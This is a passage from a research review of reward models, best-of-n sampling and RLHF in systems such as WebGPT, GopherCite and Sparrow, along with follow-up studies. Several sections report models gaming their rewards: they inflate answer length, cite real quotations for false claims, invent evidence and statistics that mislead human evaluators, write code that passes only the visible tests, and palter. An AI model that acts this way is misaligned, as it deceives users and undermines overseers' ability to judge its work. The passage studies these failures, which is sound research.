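Their data did not give a clean rule for how the best achievable score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the problem as choosing the best from a set of answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve, using only a limited number of pairwise comparisons. They prove that no method can gain more than

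σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Beyond a certain point, moving the model further cannot help, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to say where it should go.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), so the exact shape is uncertain for that proxy, but the growth was very slow either way. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise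 to flip a third of the labels.

If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 16,000 to 32,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 3.5%. We can also apply the bound to WebGPT. With 16,000 comparisons, the data can support a move of at most 10.4 nats if p is 1, its maximum, and 5.8 nats if p is 1%. Best-of-64 moved 3.2 nats, which is within both limits, so more samples might still have helped. The RL run moved 12 nats, which exceeds both. This comparison is rough, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured for WebGPT, and much of the RL run's move may have had nothing to do with the reward.

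Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with an idealised form of RL, in which they reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per question by the e^(r/β) rule instead of training a model. The two methods followed almost the same curve. This fits the view that RL's problems in practice come from the training process rather than its objective, but an experiment without training cannot confirm it.

### GopherCite

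Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made the same comparison at DeepMind shortly after WebGPT. Their system, GopherCite, supports its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. A program sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gives the resulting pages to the model, a version of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which does not browse the web itself. The model writes its claim, then the title of the page, then the quotation. During the quotation, the software allows only words that continue a passage in the source, so the model cannot invent one.

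Instead of human demonstrations, GopherCite used tens of thousands of candidate answers that Gopher wrote after being shown a few worked examples. Contractors marked each answer as "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The supervised (SFT) model learned only from answers that passed both tests. So even this baseline contains some human judgement, unlike WebGPT's BC model, which copied whatever the demonstrators did.

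The supervised training took only 60 steps and used 5,151 question-and-answer pairs. Afterward, the model quoted correctly about 75% of the time even without the software constraint. Menick and colleagues stopped early to keep the variety of the original model's answers.

The reward model had 7 billion parameters and learned from 33,242 rated pairs. The researchers built about 5,800 of these from a fact-checking dataset to make the model better at judging evidence. The reward model also learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible. Like the raters, it saw the quotation but not the rest of the page. For RL, the researchers used advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO, for 520 steps with a KL penalty. They repeated the cycle of collecting ratings and retraining several times, adding to the data each time.

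The first test used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that mostly have short answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Natural Questions | One answer | Best of 64 | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | +29.6 |
| RL | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 74.8 ± 6.7 | +13.9 |
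| Gain from RL | +10.5 | −5.2 | |

RL raised the score by 10.5 points when the model gave one answer and lowered it by 5.2 points when the reward model chose from 64. With only 115 questions, these differences amount to 12 and 6 questions. The intervals for SFT and RL overlap in both columns (42.7 to 58.1 against 53.4 to 68.4 for one answer, and 73.9 to 86.1 against 68.1 to 81.5 for the best of 64). Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so the uncertainty of the difference itself is a better guide. If the four results are treated as independent, RL's gain is 10.5 ± 10.7 points and its loss is 5.2 ± 9.1. The gain is borderline, and the loss could easily be due to chance.

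The evidence for an interaction is slightly stronger. RL's effect was 15.7 points worse with best-of-64 than without it, give or take 14. This is fair evidence that the benefits of RL and best-of-n overlap on these questions, but there is no good evidence that RL does harm. Choosing from the SFT model's answers gained nearly 30 points, which is far too much to be chance.

Menick and colleagues offer two guesses about why RL did worse. The first is the loss of variety that Nakano and colleagues also suspected. The second is that four fifths of the questions in RL training came from ELI5, so RL may have tuned the model for long explanations and made it worse at short facts. They tested neither guess, but their results on 121 ELI5 questions are consistent with the second.

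| ELI5 | One answer | Best of n | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.4 ± 7.2 | 57.9 ± 7.4 (n = 64) | +21.5 |
| RL | 46.3 ± 7.5 | 66.9 ± 7.0 (n = 16) | +20.6 |
| Gain from RL | +9.9 | +9.0 | |

On ELI5, RL kept nearly all of its lead after reranking. The two reranked systems used different numbers of samples because the researchers reported RL at the setting that had worked best for it. This favors RL slightly, although the researchers say it led at every number of samples they tried. When raters instead compared each system's answers with the top Reddit answers, with both systems using 64 samples, they preferred RL's answers 42.9% of the time and SFT's 41.7% of the time, a negligible difference.

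Raters found the RL model's ELI5 answers less plausible when the reward model chose them from larger sets, which hints at over-optimisation. RL had already pushed the model towards high-scoring answers, so choosing the highest-scoring ones may have picked out answers that the reward model scored too highly.

GopherCite also provides an indirect test of the idea that best-of-n benefits from unpredictable web pages. The SFT model's single answers scored 58.3% when it was limited to Wikipedia and 50.4% when it used the open web. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised these scores to 74.8% and 80.0%, gains of 16.5 and 29.6 points. We would expect a larger gain on the open web if part of the benefit comes from choosing among good and bad pages, though with so few questions the difference might be chance.

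In all three comparisons, a single answer from an RL model achieved roughly a third to a half of the gain from choosing the best of 64 answers. Measured in log-odds, as for preference rates, the share was 43% in WebGPT, and in GopherCite it was 31% on Natural Questions and 47% on ELI5.

The reward model was also useful without RL. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. The reward model identified doubtful answers better than the language model's own probabilities did. Supported and plausible answers are not always true, however, as GopherCite's poor results on TruthfulQA showed.

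### Sparrow and InstructGPT

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a chatbot that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained one kind of reward model on raters' preferences and another to predict whether a reply broke any of 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice. With best-of-8, the system wrote four replies without searching and four based on search results, and the reward models picked one.

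Here RL and best-of-n worked well together. Raters liked the prompted, supervised and RL models more when each answer was chosen from eight replies, and RL with best-of-8 gave the best balance of preferred answers and few broken rules. This may be because half of the eight replies used search results and half did not, so the reward models had different replies to choose from even if RL had made the model less varied. The researchers also kept collecting ratings of their newest models, which should have reduced over-optimisation. They did not test either explanation.

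When the supervised model gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer supported and plausible 57% of the time. An RL model that chose between one reply with search and one without reached 68%. The 11-point difference is too large to be chance, but it includes the effect of choosing between two replies. The original model, with only a good prompt, scored higher than either of these models, reaching 70% when it chose whether to search. Sparrow's best version reached 78%.

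InstructGPT had the clearest gain from RL. Its answers were preferred to the supervised baseline's 73% of the time, and its margin over 50% was about three times that of RL in WebGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the baseline with models fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN, which won against it 26.8% and 29.8% of the time. InstructGPT answered written instructions without a browser, so its reward did not depend on which pages it opened. Its reward model was also trained on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, roughly twice the number of comparisons used for WebGPT's. Either difference might have helped, as might a baseline that left more room for improvement. WebGPT's 58% is not typical of the gain from RL.

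### Training a model towards best-of-n

Best-of-n is effective but takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model could learn to write the winning answer in one attempt. The most direct way is to fine-tune the model on the winning answers, which is behaviour cloning where the demonstrations come from best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n this way to further fine-tune Llama 2.

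Raters would prefer a perfect copy of WebGPT's best-of-64 system to the BC model 68% of the time, and the copy would need one session per question instead of 64. A real copy would probably fall short, particularly in a browser, where some winning attempts succeeded because they happened to find a useful page. Training the language model on winning attempts gives it the reward model's information without any RL. So even if a system beats plain BC with a single attempt per question, that doesn't show it needed RL.

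Later methods copy the whole distribution of winning answers rather than a sample of them. They rely on the fact that best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. A trainer can estimate u by scoring a handful of other answers to the same question, which shows roughly how much the answer's probability should change. The formula also works when n is not a whole number, so developers can finely adjust the strength of the effect. In their survey, Beirami and colleagues list four such projects, by Gui, Amini, Sessa and Qiu, each with colleagues. They report that one of these also found best-of-n to be a sensible target to copy, because it comes close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, at least for models whose individual answers are all very unlikely.

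Other work reduces the computation that best-of-n itself needs. Instead of writing n complete answers, a system can write n versions of the next stretch of text, keep the best and continue from there. A bad start then wastes only a few words instead of a whole answer. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. However, the method requires scoring unfinished answers, and an ordinary reward model is trained to score only complete ones.

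A developer who intends to keep using best-of-n needs a different kind of training. Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the goal of RL so that it rewards the best answer in a group and not the average one:

average of max(r(x, y₁), …, r(x, yₙ))

The trainer can credit each answer with the amount by which the group's best score would fall without it. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the top one gets credit for 0.2, the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, and the others get none. Ordinary RL would compare each answer with the average of 0.525 and so would also reward the answer that scored 0.7. Under the new goal, a risky attempt that fails is not penalized as long as another attempt succeeds, so training no longer pushes the model towards the consistent score of 0.6 in the earlier example.

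This deals with the loss of variety but not with errors in the reward model. It may even make them worse, since a single answer that the reward model badly overrates can get the highest score in its group and receive all the credit.

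## Whether better-rated answers are better answers

A reward model can overrate an answer because it learned its raters' preferences badly, or because the raters overrated such answers themselves. We can't detect the second problem from preference rates, which measure only which answer people chose. WebGPT's raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' overall but rated the two about equally accurate. How much a training step improves answers therefore depends on how we define quality.

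### Preferred, supported, true and complete

People could mean at least four things by a good answer: raters prefer it to another answer, the source it cites supports it, it is true, or it is complete, meaning it tells readers what they wanted to know. These qualities often occur together, but not always. The first three examples below come from GopherCite, DeepMind's system that supports its answers with quotations, and the last comes from GPT-3.

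| Question | Answer | What is right with it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | They are the only fruit that does | The quoted page supports it | It explains nothing |
| On what day did the pubs run dry in the poem "9-3"? | Saturday 17 March 1977 | It is a plausible reply | The quoted lines give no date |
| What does drinking Red Bull give you? | Wings | The quoted page supports it | It is false |
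| What happens if you smash a mirror? | I have no comment | It contains no falsehood | It tells the reader nothing |

Preference is the hardest of the four to interpret, because raters may prefer an answer for many different reasons. When Menick and colleagues had raters compare GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers, the raters often chose based on an answer's structure rather than its content. One rater found it hard to say which answer was more credible when both gave much the same information in different words.

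Nakano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false statement. Some are failures of training, such as a garbled paraphrase, and better training should make them rarer. Others are what they call "imitative falsehoods", which the training objective favours, so they would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. For a model that copies people, these include the misconceptions those people share. Much the same applies to RL. If raters believe something false, or can't tell that it is false, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will give it a high score, and better optimisation will make it more common.

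### How much of the gain is length

Length is a good place to start because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 19,600 of the WebGPT comparisons that OpenAI had released. They then used PPO with this reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions (the SFT model). Simulated judges (language models prompted to act as raters) compared answers to 500 questions from before and after PPO.

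The researchers repeated this with two other datasets. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, with users' votes instead of raters' verdicts. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, which its creators produced by prompting a model for a better and a worse reply.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
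| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens each. They compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers. The grouping matters because the average reward can rise through length alone. If short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%, the average reward rises by 0.8, although answers of any given length score no higher than before. On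 the WebGPT data, nearly all of the gain came from a shift toward longer answers.

The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because PPO made the WebGPT answers so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. The researchers therefore tried a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The reward then rose by only 0.20, and length still accounted for all but 15% of that gain.

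Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

Reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1, and one of 230 scores 0.53. Judges preferred the model trained on this reward to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the two rewards did about equally well.

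Two results suggest that length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. The model trained on the length formula wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained on the learned reward. And when the researchers took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, kept it from repeating itself or rambling, so it had to approach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

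The reward model's accuracy helps explain this. It picked the answer that raters preferred in 61.5% of comparisons, while always picking the longer answer would have been right in 55.7%. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, so length alone could account for about half of the variation in score (0.72² is 0.52). For most comparisons, its predictions never became confident during training. The confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, including most of those that were wrong.

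With a reward model like this, best-of-n would also favor longer answers, so replacing RL with it would not remove the bias. If scores and lengths follow bell curves, the top-scoring answer of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above average in score. With a correlation of 0.72 between score and length, it would also be about 1.7 standard deviations longer than average.

None of this shows that OpenAI's RL gain came from length. Singhal and colleagues used a much smaller model, which had no browser and had never trained on OpenAI's demonstrations. Their judges were simulated and may have favoured long answers themselves. OpenAI's largest reward model had 175 billion parameters and may have learned more from the same comparisons. The 58% win rate for RL in both experiments is a coincidence. Singhal and colleagues' experiment does show that a gain of this size can appear even when the reward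 model has learned little except to score longer answers higher.

Longer answers can also be better. Someone who asks why the sky is blue probably wants more than one sentence, and Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate. On Stack, about half of the gain was unrelated to length. This may be because technical answers differ in other ways that are easy to learn, or because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

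In one attempt to reduce the bias, they added training pairs in which the worse-rated answer to a question counted as better than a good answer to a different question, so that relevance mattered more. With the new reward model, PPO produced WebGPT answers of 139 tokens instead of 230. Judges preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so for these judges the extra 90 or so tokens added almost nothing.

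In another attempt, the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO, and judges preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced comparisons was right only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance. Apart from length, there was apparently little in those comparisons that a 7-billion-parameter model could learn.

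### Supported answers that are false

Raters who check sources should be less swayed by style, and GopherCite's raters checked them for every answer. Its best versions gave supported and plausible answers to most questions in its two main tests. But when Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored poorly on truthfulness.

Raters graded the same answers in two ways. In one, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether the answer was supported and plausible. In the other, raters saw the answer without the quotation, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and informative.

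| System | Supported and plausible | True and informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a prompt | not measured | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, best-of-16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

This version of GopherCite used a reward model to choose among 16 answers from the supervised model. It had no RL, so the result is not evidence against RL in particular. Raters' judgements had still influenced it through both the supervised training and the reward model.

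The share of true answers fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, apparently because GopherCite gave far fewer answers that were true but uninformative (0.2%, down from 9.8%). The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed, going from 21.2% to 22.2%. Training made the answers more direct and added evidence to them, but it did not make the model any better at avoiding misconceptions.

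GopherCite supported the false answers with real quotations. For the claim that Red Bull gives you wings, it quoted a page that mentions the drink's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these claims were not literally true. But the training data had not covered slogans and fiction, and the quotations did, in a sense, support the answers.

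Menick and colleagues also see a problem with requiring a quotation for every answer. Under that rule, a false answer with a source can score better than a true answer without one. GopherCite would need a page to quote in order to say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, and hardly anyone writes pages denying such things. It did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because some articles debunk the myth that we use only 10%.

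Raters also judged whether sources supported WebGPT's answers, yet 54% of its answers on the same test were both true and informative. WebGPT might have done better because its raters paid attention to whether sources were trustworthy, or because it could look for a better page, but the two systems also had different base models and graders.

Nakano and colleagues still expected problems, because their procedure rewards a model for citing whatever raters will find convincing, even if the passages are not a fair sample of the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they thought the problem would get worse with more capable models and more contentious subjects. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so users may trust it more than they should. One remedy they suggest is debate, in which models learn to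 find evidence both for and against a claim.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for RL against a reward model of human preferences.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 example arguments, then trained two versions of it with PPO. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies.

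The second task was programming. A 7-billion-parameter coding model first learned from correct programs, then trained with PPO, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward was meant to resemble human checking, since people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

Evaluators then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The 35 people who judged the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

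| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after PPO | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after PPO | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. A simple equation shows how approval can rise while accuracy stays the same:

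Approval = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

About half of the answers in the reading task were wrong. With the general reward, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 23.5 points, which by itself would raise approval by about 12 points. Measured approval rose by 9.4 points, so more convincing wrong answers could account for the whole increase. This calculation is rough because Wen and colleagues measured acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that both models got wrong.

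The evaluators were as careful after PPO as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before PPO it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments ended up defending the other answer. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. One argument included made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing.

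The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after PPO passed every test the evaluator ran but only 26.8% of the full test set. The imitation model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less, so the problem lay mostly in the reward rather than in PPO.

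In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code for the reading task cut each story to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was given none of the story. Because the model usually had too little text to find the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, the model could hardly learn anything except how to sound right. When they reran the original setup, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

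Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B to fit it in, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The large gain therefore required the full story, but the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline.

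Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the text out deliberately. They argued that real raters do not have time to check a long article, so a reward model without the article is a fair imitation of flawed supervision. But the original paper does not mention this choice and presents the setup as standard. Most developers would try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way of answering.

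The criticism does not undermine all of the evidence. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the PPO models, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment. They also retrained only one of the three versions. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, so they are less likely to explain the whole result. But the study is weak evidence that RL usually makes models more misleading, and better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the reward model has the information that determines which answer is right.

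WebGPT and GopherCite fall between these two setups. Their reward models received the quoted passages but not the pages around them, so they could learn whether a quotation supported a claim but could not directly learn whether the quotation was typical of the page or of the evidence as a whole.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims, and more often misled people with statements that were literally true ("paltering").

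### Copying a confident style

Imitation can also raise ratings without improving accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, using up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

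The researchers then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, the set of real search queries that Menick and colleagues also used.

| Training | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT replies | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Training both models to imitate its replies to all kinds of prompts made them less accurate, although crowd workers rated their answers highly. Their scores on tests of coding and general knowledge did not improve either, even with more of the same data.

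The models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. Imitation training raised the share of replies that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. A second reply from ChatGPT used a list only 83% of the time. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two RL algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong.

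Style is probably easier to copy because it appears in nearly every demonstration, while a particular fact may appear in only one. Demonstrations can teach content if enough of them cover the right subject. The training in the last row of the table used only about 6,000 examples, but it closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The office-work model that copied Claude Opus 4.5 also made large gains on tasks much like its demonstrations.

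Imitation and RL can thus both produce answers that sound better than they are. A model trained by imitation copies the confidence of the demonstrations, which it may lack the knowledge to justify. RL can make answers more persuasive than the demonstrations if persuasive answers score higher, as happened when a model invented evidence in the reading task.

Even this division of blame is uncertain in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, because ChatGPT had itself been trained with RLHF, so some of the style that the smaller models copied may have come from RL. Human demonstrators could teach different habits. WebGPT's demonstrators had to collect passages before writing, so a model that copied them learned to look for sources as well as to sound confident.

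## Why reinforcement learning can add anything to the data

When developers add RL to a BC model, they usually add information too. WebGPT's reward model learned from comparisons that the BC model had never seen, so the improvement in the answers is easy to explain. It is harder to explain why most studies find that RL with a reward model gives better results than methods that train on the same comparisons directly, such as DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model first can only lose information. Everything in the reward model about raters' preferences comes from the comparisons, and processing data cannot add information to it (the "data processing inequality"). The answers that the model writes during RL add no information about those preferences either, because the reward model scores them and no person does.

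### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same model. The simplest version has no penalty for moving away from a starting model. The direct route scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability and fits these scores to the comparisons with the usual reward model loss. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 and answer B 0.3, it predicts that raters prefer A with probability sigmoid(log 0.5 − log 0.3), which is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

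The longer route fits a separate reward model r with the same loss, then looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(y) + entropy of the policy

where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its answers. The theorem has two main premises. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the same scores as the policies can, and both optimisations must find the true optimum. The proof then takes three steps:

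1. Both routes minimise the same loss over the same set of scores, so they find the same scores. The reward r(y) equals log π̂(y), where π̂ is the policy that the direct route found.
2. The policy with the highest average reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y).
3. Since e^(log π̂(y)) is just π̂(y), and these probabilities already add up to one, RL ends at π̂.

In the example, A's reward is log 0.5, and RL gives A a probability of 0.5 again. The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few of the possible answers. A second theorem replaces the entropy with a KL penalty and shows that RL then matches DPO, as long as the model can represent the best solution.

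The premise about scores is fairly realistic, because developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model. If the theorem predicted practical results well, RL would waste computing power.

### Summaries with everything else held equal

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training by having models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters learn to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised model and learned from the same comparisons, and both versions used DPO. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO.

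With the same starting model and number of training steps, online training scored about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A second offline pass over the human comparisons did not close the gap. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline training, without any new human judgements. That model improved on the mathematical objective too, which combines fit to the comparisons with closeness to the starting model, so the way GPT-4o judges summaries cannot fully explain the gain.

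This was a mild form of RL because the model wrote its summaries in one batch before training, while PPO collects new answers throughout training. The experiment therefore tests using a reward model on a model's own answers, but provides little evidence about PPO.

### Five explanations that fall short

Perhaps models learn more from feedback on their own answers. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and that with enough computation one could find the best policy for a reward model without sampling any answers. This argument is weaker than their experimental ones because it shows only that the samples are unnecessary in principle. Real training has limited computation and may still benefit from them.

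Drift does not seem to fully explain the gap between DPO and online methods. DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, so it has little control over how the probabilities of other answers change. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap, and some offline methods do well without one. Swamy and colleagues also used the same form of regularisation for both routes.

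Nearly tripling the number of posts in online training barely changed the win rate. This suggests that online samples don't help by making the optimisation easier, as filling in extra cells makes a Sudoku easier even if the original cells already determine the solution. If they did, more samples should have helped more.

Reward models might also benefit more from varied data, since the best public ones learn from a wide range of comparisons. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which every summary came from the supervised model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the offline model.

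The last rival explanation is that reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar answers. This has some support, because an ordinary reward model was better at picking the best of n summaries than the scores implied by a DPO policy. However, the reward model was also more accurate on summaries like those in its training data. It is still unclear why, since both started from the same model and were trained on the same comparisons.

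### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good judge can be much simpler than a good writer. It is easier to notice that a summary leaves out the main point than to write one that includes it. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a reward model may learn a simple rule that explains the comparisons. RL then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Direct training has to search among all policies, including many that are not the best for any simple rule.

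On this account, RL adds no information about raters but narrows the search. By a third theorem, an RL step that works perfectly finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, out of all the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. There is some evidence that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of n summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

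If the explanation is right, online training should help less where judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler, and online training then added at most about 1 percentage point. Next they made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which essentially counts the words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A perfect judge would need that human summary for every post, and a writer who had it could just copy it. Online training brought no gain here, although there was room for improvement, since more offline training still raised the score slightly.

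Both results fit the explanation, but both tests also changed other things. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the comparisons cover a larger share of them, which should also help DPO if drift was the problem. Under ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict scores that depended on a text it was not given. It may have predicted them poorly, in which case no method could gain much from it.

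If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough comparisons, because direct training would eventually have all the examples it needs. But the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of data. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small. That may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test. A gap that persisted with vastly more comparisons would be evidence against the explanation.

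Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one part of the argument. A policy whose own probabilities are used as scores is an "implicit" reward model, which is usually less accurate than an ordinary one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both does not explain its lower accuracy. To score every correct answer at least δ points above every wrong one, it need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), where β is the coefficient in DPO. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A model that began with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore score every correct answer above every wrong one and still write a correct answer less than once in 40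 million attempts.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. An implicit reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter language model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than an ordinary reward model (98.0%), but it never produced a correct route itself.

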